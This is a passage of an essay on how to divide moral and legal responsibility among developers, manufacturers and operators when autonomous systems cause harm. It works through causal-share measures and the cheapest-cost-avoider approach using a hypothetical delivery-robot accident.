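# Dividing moral and legal responsibility for harm caused by autonomous systems

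## Who contributes to a harm, and what there is to divide

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots, and software agents that book travel or deal with customers. When such a system injures somebody or costs them money, there are usually several contributors, meaning people or organisations whose acts or omissions helped cause the harm. For example, one company wrote the software, another built the machine, a third put it to work, and somebody was assigned to watch it.

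How to divide responsibility among contributors to a harm is an old question in law and moral philosophy, and those who would divide it disagree about the measure. Some go by how much each contributor did to cause the harm, others by who could most easily have prevented it, by the duties of each contributor's role, or by who stood to gain. Still others would not divide responsibility at all, at least where the victim is concerned. They would let her collect the whole loss from any one contributor, or treat an entire company as a single wrongdoer and ask no further about the people inside it. All of these positions presuppose a list of candidates for responsibility and some idea of what they would be sharing.

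### The usual contributors

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, divides making and running an AI system into seven steps. These are collecting and preparing data, training a model on it, designing the product that will contain the model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), testing, releasing the system to users, and monitoring it in use. One company may do all of this, or a different company may do each step, and some steps repeat after release. A robot or a car also involves the makers of its body, sensors and brakes. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) also includes individuals, from programmers and safety engineers to operators and managers, as well as regulators and the bodies that certify systems.

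Being on this list does not settle much about a party's responsibility. In an article on AI supply chains, summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh point out that some firms supply only background services that make no real difference to the outcome. The other firms' contributions to the outcome are not all the same.

In a medical case from the Law Commission, a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a contractor, which has fine-tuned someone else's model using data prepared by a specialist firm. The system then harms a patient. The hospital clearly owes the patient a duty of care and could have stopped using the system at any time, but it may have had little say in the design. The data firm has never heard of the patient but may have had considerable influence on the diagnosis. A court deciding who owed the patient a duty would consider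 closeness to the victim and control over the harm, and in this case the two factors point to different firms.

Sometimes no single firm's component is at fault. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes risks that arise only when components from several suppliers interact, and that nobody sees until the system is in use. Suppliers may also withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons. The paper concludes that responsibility should follow each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria are sensible, but the paper does not rank them, which leaves open the hard cases, where different criteria would divide responsibility differently.

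### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state, he argued, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for a decision to any of them. People usually respond by assigning responsibility according to the hierarchy or by holding the group collectively responsible, but Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask of each official whether their conduct was a cause of the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

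That method works better than one might expect, because many of the excuses people offer are bad. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses a common one: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organisation, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible for something that several people did. Thompson therefore widens the test of causation, so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

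He also admits that after an oil spill or a banking collapse, we can blame every individual as much as they deserve and still find the damage out of all proportion to what they did, even taken together. If he is right, judging every individual accurately can still leave part of the harm unaccounted for.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum carried the problem into computing in 1996. She treated it as one of four barriers to accountability, alongside the habit of regarding bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and a software industry that owned its products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper of which Nissenbaum is a co-author, restate the four levels at which she found many hands at work:

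- Companies produce software in settings where no single person answers for all the development decisions.
- Inside those companies, scattered groups of engineers write different modules, and often borrow others from outside.
- The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable themselves.
- Hardware contributes too, so that after an accident it can be hard to tell whether the code failed, the machine failed, or the two did not fit together.

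Machine learning has added to the number of contributors. Developers now build on models that other companies have trained, so a single component of a product may itself be the work of many people. Bias introduced by the choice of data can grow at later stages, which are handled by people who had no part in that choice. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

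Their optimism is about evidence, though. Investigators may fail to discover who did what. Even if they succeed, and have every log file and email, they still have to decide how much responsibility each contributor bears, and more evidence of the same kind will not settle that.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible." Porter and colleagues adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four things people mean when they call somebody responsible for an accident.

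The plainest way to contribute to a harm is to cause it. A contributor need only be a cause, not the main one. Porter and colleagues test for this with the NESS condition, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. This holds even if a second sufficient set was present at the same time.

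When people say that the maintenance crew is responsible for the brakes, they mean that the crew *has a duty*. The duty may be a task in a job description, a moral requirement or a legal one, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty is fairly assigned only if the person can actually carry it out. They consider it unfair, for example, to expect a human to take over a self-driving vehicle instantaneously.

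*Deserving blame* requires more. The person must have been a cause of the harm, been able to do otherwise, been in a position to foresee the result, and fallen short of some standard of care towards others. Blameworthiness is the amount of blame somebody deserves, and it comes in degrees because control and foresight do.

*Owing compensation* is one form of liability, which is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. In English-speaking countries, most accident claims rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the duty was meant to guard against that kind of harm.

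These senses are closely connected in negligence, where someone owes compensation only if they had a duty and caused harm by breaching it. Elsewhere the connection is looser. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defective product, without proof that it was careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself.

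In 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Who was responsible for her death depends on the sense of "responsible" intended. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, and they also note well-documented engineering failures, which makes the engineering side a cause as well. Yet prosecutors did not charge the company, and only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, was held criminally liable.

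### What has a total, and what can be taken apart

Responsibility can be divided into shares when it means compensation, because compensation has a fixed total. Once a court has valued a loss, each contributor's share is a fraction of that sum, and if one contributor pays less, either another pays more or the victim is not fully compensated. Blame may have no fixed total, so a contributor could deserve a high or low degree of it without holding a share of anything. Duties are not necessarily divided among the people who hold them either. When two inspectors must both check the same brakes, each has the whole duty to check them.

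Lawyers also distinguish harms by whether they are divisible, meaning that one can say which part each contributor caused. Suppose one company's robot breaks a woman's wrist and another company's robot breaks her ankle. Each injury has its own cause and medical bills, so each company can pay for the one its robot caused. Some illnesses are divisible only roughly. If a worker loses hearing over twenty years in two noisy factories, it may be possible to split the loss by the years spent in each.

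An indivisible harm, of which death is the clearest example, cannot be divided this way among those who contributed to it. If two vehicles collide and throw a passenger through a window, she has one set of injuries, and no doctor can say which driver caused which fracture.

When a harm cannot be separated into parts caused by different contributors, compensation can still be divided in any proportion, but the shares need some other basis, such as how careless each contributor was or how cheaply each could have avoided the accident. Most accidents with a single victim and a single impact cause harm of this kind, and these are the cases for which the rival proposals for dividing responsibility are needed.

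### Why the machine gets no share

The lists above do not include the robot, although it was closer to the accident than anyone and its action was a cause under the NESS test. Why shouldn't it bear a share of the responsibility?

An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and it owns nothing with which to pay compensation. If a court assigned the system a share of the responsibility, the victim would receive that much less and the companies that built and ran the system would pay less. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement from July 2026, also starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement concludes that existing English law can generally deal with these harms by allocating responsibility among the people and companies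 involved.

Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting but intends nothing. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) explains that, on the usual philosophical accounts, control over an action requires intentions, a psychology that responds to moral reasons, or desires about what sort of person to be. He finds none of these in autonomous systems. Blaming them would also be pointless, because blame is supposed to make wrongdoers acknowledge the reasons they ignored and do better next time. Goetze likens blaming a machine to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather.

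Goetze limits his claim to the technology that existed when he wrote, and the moral argument could weaken as systems change. The legal argument does not depend on any view about machine minds, and only a change in the law would undermine it. One such change would be to give AI legal personality, which the Law Commission raises as a potentially radical option, while suggesting that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it.

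California, by contrast, has barred one argument that defendants might use to shift responsibility to the machine. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026, as the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* records. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

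The measure was largely a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators, reports no case in which the defence had succeeded. It describes one attempt to use it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

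Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Subdivision (c) of the enacted text addresses that worry. It lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A court or jury assesses comparative fault by dividing fault among the parties in percentages. Defendants therefore cannot use the machine as an excuse, but the people and companies involved can still dispute how much of the fault each should bear.

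The rule that a company may not plead that its robot acted by itself is probably narrower than it sounds. The company may still plead that nobody could have foreseen what the robot did, and with machine learning the two pleas can rest on much the same facts. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passed every test and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant while cleaning. English courts would probably call the harm foreseeable, because they do not require anyone to have foreseen the exact mechanism. But if every company took all reasonable precautions, a negligence claim fails against all of them, which lawyers call a liability gap. A rule for dividing damages does not help there, because it applies only when at least one party is liable.

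### The delivery robot

We can compare the rules by applying them to the same hypothetical accident. A delivery robot hits and injures a pedestrian, causing her a loss of $1,000,000. Three companies contributed. The developer's software failed to detect her, the manufacturer had fitted weak brakes, and the courier firm using the robot had overloaded it.

The injury needed the software fault together with either the weak brakes or the overloading, and all three were present. She would have been unhurt if the software had detected her. The robot would still have hit her with good brakes, because it was overloaded, or with a proper load, because its brakes were weak. The case therefore combines joint causation, in which a harm needs several causes together and none is enough alone, with overdetermination, in which more than one sufficient set of causes is present at once. Here, the software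 fault and the weak brakes make one set, and the software fault and the overloading make the other.

The maker and the courier firm can each truthfully say that the accident would have happened even without its own mistake. Thompson rejected this excuse, and under the NESS test both companies were causes, along with the developer. The harm is indivisible because there was one collision and nobody can tell which part of her injuries came from the brakes.

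Without any precautions, the chance of the accident was one in five. The table gives the other facts, including what it would have cost each company to avoid its own failure.

| | Developer | Maker | Courier firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Software missed the pedestrian | Weak brakes | Overloaded the robot |
| Cost of avoiding that failure | $90,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit from the robot | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
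| Fault found by the court | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Able to pay | Yes | Yes | No, insolvent |
| People inside the company | 200 engineers | No further facts | A loader who had no time to weigh the cargo |

The parties rank differently depending on the measure. The developer's failure is the only one whose absence would have spared the pedestrian, but the developer earned the least and the court found it least at fault. The courier firm could have avoided its mistake for the least money, made the most profit and bears the largest percentage of fault, but it cannot pay.

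## Dividing by causal contribution

One way to divide responsibility is by causation, so that each contributor is responsible for the harm to the degree that it caused it. Most people already accept that nobody is responsible for a harm they had no part in causing, and it seems natural to add that a larger part in causing it means more responsibility. This approach would also have courts decide how much a company's product contributed to the harm, which seems to be a matter of fact, whereas how careless the company was is partly a matter of opinion.

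### Proportionality and partial liability

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Sara Bernstein uses the name Proportionality for the principle that an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportional to her part in causing it. The principle applies only if other things are equal, so Bernstein compares agents with the same intentions and duties. Only an agent's actual contribution counts, not what she would have contributed if events had gone differently.

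In *Partial Liability* (2017), Kaiserman argues for a similar principle in tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. Tort liability is usually all or nothing, but he thinks a defendant should owe compensation only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. His argument rests on corrective justice. On this view, which he explains in his doctoral thesis, *Cause and Context* (2016), a tort claim exists to correct an injustice that one person has done to another, not to spread the costs of accidents or punish wrongdoers. A company that pays for another company's contribution would therefore be correcting an injustice it did not do.

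The principle has an awkward consequence when one of the causes is not a wrongful act. In one of Kaiserman's examples, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash. If the drunkenness contributed 60%, partial liability would seem to leave the driver owing only 60% of the loss. The victim would bear the rest, because nobody is liable for the rain. Kaiserman accepts that his theory would change the law in some respects and thinks he can defend the changes, but courts would probably need a lot of persuading to accept this one.

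### Two assassins

Proportionality is useful only if there is a fact about how much each agent contributed, and Bernstein doubts that there always is. She describes two assassins who, unaware of each other, shoot the same man. In Victim, a case of overdetermination, either bullet alone would have killed him. In Hardy Victim, a case of joint causation, the man is unusually tough and dies only because both bullets hit him. The assassins do and intend the same things in both cases, so any difference in their responsibility must come from how much they caused.

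Suppose causing something means producing it, for example by passing energy to it. Then each assassin in Victim did everything needed to kill the man, while each assassin in Hardy Victim did only part of what was needed. Proportionality then implies that the assassins in Victim are more responsible.

Suppose instead that causation is dependence, so that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In Hardy Victim, either assassin could have saved the man by not shooting, but in Victim neither could, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway. Bernstein supports this idea with a case in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at innocent children. Four press, and the fifth single-handedly prevents the launch by refusing. If dependence is what counts, the assassins in Victim are less responsible than those in Hardy Victim.

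Bernstein thinks there are good motives for both and no principled rule about which to use when judging people.

In the robot accident, the choice between the production and dependence ideas nearly reverses the ranking of the three companies. The impact injured the pedestrian. The courier firm's overloading added weight to it, and the weak brakes removed too little speed. The software passed nothing to her, because its fault was failing to detect her, so on the production idea the developer may not be a cause. On the dependence idea, the developer is the only cause, because only its failure was necessary for the injury.

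Production seems a worse guide to responsibility than dependence. Bernstein imagines a weapon that needs two button-presses, where one soldier presses her button and another dances on his. The dancer transfers more energy, but nobody would blame him more for the launch. Omissions transfer no energy, so the theory is useless for software that fails to notice things. Most of the measures that follow therefore start from dependence or from the related idea of sufficiency, meaning how far a cause was enough to bring about the effect.

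### Measuring the contributions

Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). Only the developer's conduct was necessary for the harm, so the developer would pay the whole $1,000,000 if damages were divided by this test alone. The maker and the courier firm would each escape liability because the other was also at fault, which is the excuse that Thompson rejected.

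In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that allows for degrees. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* explains it with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner was pivotal, meaning that changing it would have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was pivotal, and the voters seem less responsible. Chockler and Halpern count the smallest number of other changes, N, that would have made a vote pivotal, and set the voter's degree of responsibility at 1/(N+1). In the 6–5 win, N is 0, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 win, five other voters would have had to switch sides, so N is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

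The software fault was pivotal in the robot accident, so the developer's degree is 1. The weak brakes would have been pivotal if one thing had changed, the load being a proper one, so the maker's degree is 1/2. The courier firm's degree is also 1/2, because the improper load would have been pivotal if the brakes had been sound. These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. A court could halve them all and charge the developer $500,000 and the others $250,000 each. But that would add the fixed-sum assumption that each outcome carries a set amount of responsibility, and the measure does not need this assumption.

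Shares calculated with the Shapley value, by contrast, always add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Applying it here means adding the three failures one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and noting which failure completes a set that is sufficient for the accident. In the two orders that start with the software fault, the second failure completes the set, which is the weak brakes in one order and the overloading in the other. In the other four, the software fault completes the set. The developer's share is therefore 4/6, or about $667,000, and the other two parties' shares are 1/6 each, or about $167,000.

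These figures depend on things the companies could not control. If the courier firm had loaded the robot properly, the accident would still have happened, but it would have required both the software fault and the weak brakes, so the Shapley value would split the damages equally between their makers. The brake-maker's bill would rise from $167,000 to $500,000 because the courier firm had behaved better. Bernstein calls this proportionality luck. It extends the familiar luck by which one careless driver hits a pedestrian and another gets home safely. She regards it as a natural result of her principle, but it is harder to accept in a bill for damages, at least for the company that has to pay.

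Kaiserman holds that several events collectively cause an effect if they form a sufficient set with no unnecessary members, much as in the NESS test. He compares this to surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob join hands around the trunk, neither of them surrounds it alone, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounds it more than Bob does. She can still contribute more to surrounding it if she has longer arms. Similarly, an event either is or is not a cause of a crash, but some causes contribute more than others to causing it.

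Kaiserman measures each cause's contribution by comparing how close each came to being enough by itself. A cause's share is the probability of the effect given that cause, divided by the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes in the set. In his example, a committee of four votes unanimously not to replace dangerous equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the others one each, and three votes make a majority. If each of the other members is equally likely to vote either way, the chair's vote gives the motion a 0.875 chance of passing, and an ordinary member's vote gives it 0.625. The chair and one ordinary member are enough for a majority, and in that pair the chair contributes 0.875/(0.875 + 0.625), or about 0.58, and the member about 0.42.

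The robot accident has two sets of this kind: the software fault with the weak brakes, and the software fault with the overloading. The example does not give probabilities, so suppose that the pedestrian was in the robot's path and that each failure had an even chance of occurring, independently of the others. Given the software fault, the chance of an accident was 3/4, because at least one of the other two failures also had to occur. Given weak brakes, it was 1/2, because the software also had to fail. Dividing the first set in proportion to these chances gives the developer 0.6 and the maker 0.4. The developer and the courier firm divide the second set in the same way. The shares add up to 1 in each set and 2 overall, so a court would need a further rule to combine them. If it averaged the two sets, the developer would pay $600,000 and the maker and the courier firm $200,000 each.

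Another possibility, which Kaiserman attributes to Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, is to count how many sets each cause belongs to. The software fault belongs to two and the other failures to one each, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

| Measure | Developer | Maker | Courier firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degrees, halved | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
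| Number of sufficient sets | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Closeness to sufficiency, averaged | $600,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Shapley value | $667,000 | $167,000 | $167,000 |

The developer pays the most under every measure, but the amount varies by a factor of two between measures. Each measure assigns the maker and the courier firm equal shares, because weak brakes and overloading have the same position in the causal structure. The courier firm could have avoided its mistake for a quarter of what it would have cost the maker to avoid its own, and the court found the courier firm more at fault, but neither fact affects the shares.

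Some of the measures also fail to reflect clear causal differences. Suppose ten barrels of a chemical are enough to kill the fish in a river, and one factory dumps nine while another dumps one. Both contributions were necessary, so Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each factory a score of 1, and the Shapley value divides the damage equally. Kaiserman's measure can give the first factory a higher score, because nine barrels come much closer than one to being enough. But its scores depend on probabilities that are hard to obtain. If software faults occurred only one time in ten, with the other chances unchanged, the developer's contribution to each set would rise from 0.6 to about 0.88.

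The order of the mistakes can also matter. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, suggests measuring responsibility by how much a choice raised the chance of the outcome when it was made. Puncturing a sound tyre makes a person more responsible for the flat than puncturing one that was about to fail. This is plausible for tyres, but the maker presumably fitted the weak brakes before the courier firm overloaded the robot. If so, the overloading added nothing to the danger, since the robot could not have stopped in time anyway. Taken strictly, the test would excuse the courier firm because it made its mistake last.

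### Blame for groups

Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to solve a problem in assigning blame to members of a group. In its example, a hundred fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. An earlier formula by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner bases a person's blame on how much he believed he could lower the chance of the harm, and what he would have had to give up to do so. Under that formula, each fisherman gets almost no blame, although the group is clearly to blame.

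Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with groups. A group's blame is δ × (N − c)/N, where δ is how much its members could have lowered the chance of the harm by coordinating, c is the extra cost of doing so, and N sets how much costs count. If the group could have followed several plans, its blame is the highest figure that any of them gives. Fishermen are hardly to blame even as a group if they share no language and cannot coordinate, but very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on fines. The Shapley value then divides the whole group's blame among its members.

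They defend this last step with three requirements. The members' blame must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the members must make no difference. And if a member adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, that member must get at least as much blame in the first situation. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements, so anyone who rejects it has to give up at least one of them.

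The first requirement looks the most doubtful. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared a group's fault to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, not from a fixed amount in each. If blame is like that, there may be no reason to expect the members' portions to add up to the whole.

Either the developer alone or the maker and the courier firm together could have prevented the robot accident. If costs are ignored, the method gives the same shares as before, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But the developer's precaution would have cost $90,000, compared with $50,000 for the other two combined. If N is $150,000, slightly more than the total cost of the precautions, and coordination is free, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the developer's bill falls from $667,000 to $400,000. A larger N would raise that bill again. Friedenberg and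 Halpern leave the choice of N open and suggest that society may have to make it, so the exact shares depend on a judgment about how far expense should excuse a party.

Another objection is that under the Shapley value, agents who contribute more to a task may get more of the blame when it goes wrong, as Yahang Qi and two colleagues point out in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). If a program reads nearly all of a hospital's scans and a doctor reads the few it finds difficult, most of the mistakes will be the program's because it does most of the work. The robot's developer has a similar complaint. Detecting pedestrians is essential on every trip, so a fault there will usually be pivotal, whereas a company that supplies a less important part can be careless with little risk of blame. Qi and colleagues would judge each party by what it ought to have known.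 For example, they hold the human responsible when a system asks a human to review a difficult case and the human gets it wrong.

The Shapley value can also discourage improvement. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that an agent's blame can rise when it changes its behaviour in a way that improves the whole system's performance. For example, two warehouse robots together score 0 out of a possible 10. The first could raise the score to 1 by itself, and the second could raise it to 10 by itself, so the first gets 0.5 of the 10 points of blame and the second gets 9.5. The first robot then changes its route and secures that 1 point, but on the new route neither robot can raise the score further unless both change. The remaining 9 points of blame are split equally, so the first robot's blame rises from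 0.5 to 4.5 even though it improved the score. A liability rule with this property could penalise a company for making its product safer, unless its suppliers improved theirs at the same time.

### Courts that calculated shares

Courts have sometimes divided liability by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell sued over DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant with her to prevent miscarriage. DES caused cancer years later in some daughters of women who took it. Around 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and Sindell could not discover which had made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would owe the percentage of her damages that matched its share of sales, unless it proved it could not have supplied the pills. In 1988 the same court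 confirmed that no company would owe more than its percentage.

Market share does not measure how much each company contributed to Sindell's cancer, since most of the defendants probably had not made the pills that caused it. Across many claims, however, each company pays for roughly the harm it did. A company with 20% of the market that faces a thousand equal claims pays a fifth of each, which equals full payment for the 200 injuries it probably caused. Its payments are spread across all the claimants, not just the people it harmed. This approach depends on the products being interchangeable, which software from rival developers rarely is.

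*Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009) concerned a contaminated site in Arvin, California. A chemical distributor had polluted its own land and an adjoining plot it leased from two railway companies, then gone out of business. The trial judge had to decide how much of the clean-up cost the railways owed as the plot's owners. The plot made up 19% of the site's area, and the distributor had leased it for 45% of its time in business. The chemicals that contributed substantially to the plot's contamination accounted for two-thirds of the contamination across the site. The judge multiplied the three figures to get about 6%, then raised the result by half, to 9%, to allow for error. An appeals court rejected the calculation, but the US Supreme Court restored it.

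The judge's figures only roughly estimated how much had leaked from each place, and the judge acknowledged this by allowing for error. Pollution at least comes in amounts, so there was a quantity to estimate. The pedestrian's injuries all came from one collision, and no inspection of the robot could identify 6% of them as caused by the brakes.

Some courts estimate causal contributions to a single person's injury. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*, a study of Chinese judgments, reports that compensation can depend on how much a medical error contributed to a patient's injury. A court should ask this only after establishing that the error was a cause at all. According to the study, courts often treat these questions as one, and may use a percentage to avoid deciding whether there was causation. Any system of causal shares carries this risk, because a judge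 who is only 30% sure that a defendant caused the harm may be tempted to award 30% of the damages as a compromise.

### Whether causation has degrees

All these calculations work only if one cause can contribute more than another, which many lawyers and some philosophers deny. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, states that "there are no degrees of factual cause" (quoted in Kaiserman).

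Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that this does not follow. A belief is either justified or not, yet one belief can be better justified than another. In his example, Billy and Suzy must pick 1,000 apples, and Billy picks 400 while Suzy picks 600. The job depends on both, but Suzy contributes more. Demirtas admits that it is harder to speak of portions when several people kill someone together. For harms like that, probability may be a better measure. If a driver with slightly poor eyesight crashes in a heavy storm, the storm seems more of a cause than the eyesight because it did more to make a crash likely.

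Michael Zimmerman raised a more difficult objection in 1985. Even a lone gunman depends on other conditions to kill, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest. In Hardy Victim, each assassin's conditions include the other's bullet. Zimmerman saw no reason why this would make either assassin less responsible than a lone killer.

People usually count the second bullet as a cause and the missing vest as part of the background, but the distinction depends on what they choose to take for granted. Kaiserman accepts this, and notes that the drunk driver's contribution to the crash is much smaller if the design of the tyres and the slope of the road also count as causes. If damages followed causal contribution, every defendant's lawyers would have a reason to argue that more things count as causes.

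The best-known sceptic is the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, she discusses the common argument that civilians in war are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to the fighting. The argument assumes that causation comes in degrees, which she denies. Part of her case is the puzzle about the assassins. An assassin contributes more in Victim in one way and more in Hardy Victim in another, and she finds nothing to settle which way matters for responsibility. She concludes that the appearance of degrees is an illusion, which philosophers can mostly explain away. *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees*, a direct reply, argues that she has not given enough support for that last claim.

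Other philosophers try to solve the puzzle by proposing that, where responsibility is concerned, a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being sufficient. One reason is that, in the river case, the factory that dumped nine barrels seems more responsible than the factory that dumped one, although both were necessary. Another is that a polluter who dumps enough to kill all the fish should not become less responsible because a second and a third company do the same. By this standard, each assassin contributes more in Victim than in Hardy Victim. These philosophers argue that the contrary intuition arises because each assassin in Hardy Victim could have prevented the death, whereas the assassins in Victim could not. In their view, this ability matters morally but does not increase an assassin's causal contribution.

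This seems the most promising reply to Sartorio. It fits the robot accident quite well, since it explains why the position of the developer, who alone could have prevented the accident, feels special. But it does not help much with dividing damages. If three polluters each dump enough to kill the fish, each contributes fully, and a full contribution does not correspond to a share of the loss.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, think the debate about degrees of causation is unnecessary. Every theory of causal degrees defines them in terms of something else, such as probability, necessity or energy, so people could use that directly. Suppose one director loses a company $1,000,000 through mild carelessness, and another loses it $100,000 through gross negligence. A court can compare the losses or the negligence, and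 asking who was "more of a cause" of the bankruptcy adds nothing. Baron and colleagues make the same point about their own paper. One author might supply the idea, another most of the hours and a third most of the words, and no single number would be enough to decide how much thanks each deserves.

They are probably right for the purpose of dividing damages. A judge who learns that causation has degrees still has to choose between the Shapley value, under which the robot's developer would pay $667,000, and the number of sufficient sets, under which it would pay $500,000. The facts of the accident don't favour either figure, so the judge would have to choose on other grounds, such as which rule would do more to prevent future accidents.

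## Dividing by capacity to prevent the harm

Another approach, meant mainly to prevent future accidents, holds each contributor responsible according to its power to have prevented the harm. This seems fair, because it spares people who could have done nothing. It also places the cost on those who can change their behaviour to prevent further harm. A courier firm that has to pay for overloading its robots will start weighing the cargo, whereas charging somebody with no say over the cargo would not make the robots safer.

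Automation strengthens the argument. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) observe that control moves from users to producers as systems become more autonomous, and think this may justify moving responsibility to producers too. The law already applies this reasoning to animals and children, whose behaviour is also hard to predict. The person supervising them is often liable because that person can reduce the risk.

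### Control, knowledge and cost

The moral version builds on two of the usual conditions for blame, that a person could have done otherwise and could have foreseen the result. In 2013, the computer scientists Bulling and Dastani proposed a formal test of the first condition, based on whether an agent or a group had the capacity to avoid the outcome. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, contrast this test with Chockler and Halpern's measure, which starts from an outcome and works back through its causes. A company can apply the capacity test before an accident as well as after one. Knowledge is a separate condition. A girl who kills her father while playing with a pistol could have left it alone, but she may not deserve blame if she did not know what a pistol can do.

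The test has to cover groups as well as individuals. Otherwise the maker and the courier firm, which could have avoided the robot accident only by acting together, would escape responsibility with the excuse that Thompson rejected.

In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asks the related question of who should remedy bad situations that already exist. One answer he considers is the capacity principle, which assigns the job according to each agent's ability to do it. On this principle, the strongest swimmer on the beach should rescue a drowning child. Miller worries that the principle confuses how effective a rescuer would be with how great a burden the rescue would place on her. The strongest swimmer may be terrified, and if she is only slightly better than the next one, it is not obvious that she should go.

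In *The Capacity to Aid*, a blog post on Miller's article, Ballivian (2019) replies that the cost of helping does not affect a person's capacity to help. Suppose two people could save the child equally well, but the water would ruin one person's work clothes. Ballivian holds that they have the same capacity and equally strong obligations.

That may be right about rescues, but a rule for accidents can hardly ignore cost, because almost any company could have prevented almost any accident by spending enough money or not selling the machine. In the robot case, the developer was the most effective preventer because it needed nobody's help, but its precaution would have cost $90,000, while the other two companies' precautions would have cost $50,000 combined.

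### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic version focuses on cost. Its best-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

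The robot had a one in five chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, so the expected loss (P × L) was $200,000. A precaution is worth taking only if it lowers the risk, and how much it lowers the risk depends on what the other companies are doing. The fact that each company's precaution would have cost less than $200,000 therefore doesn't by itself show that all three were negligent.

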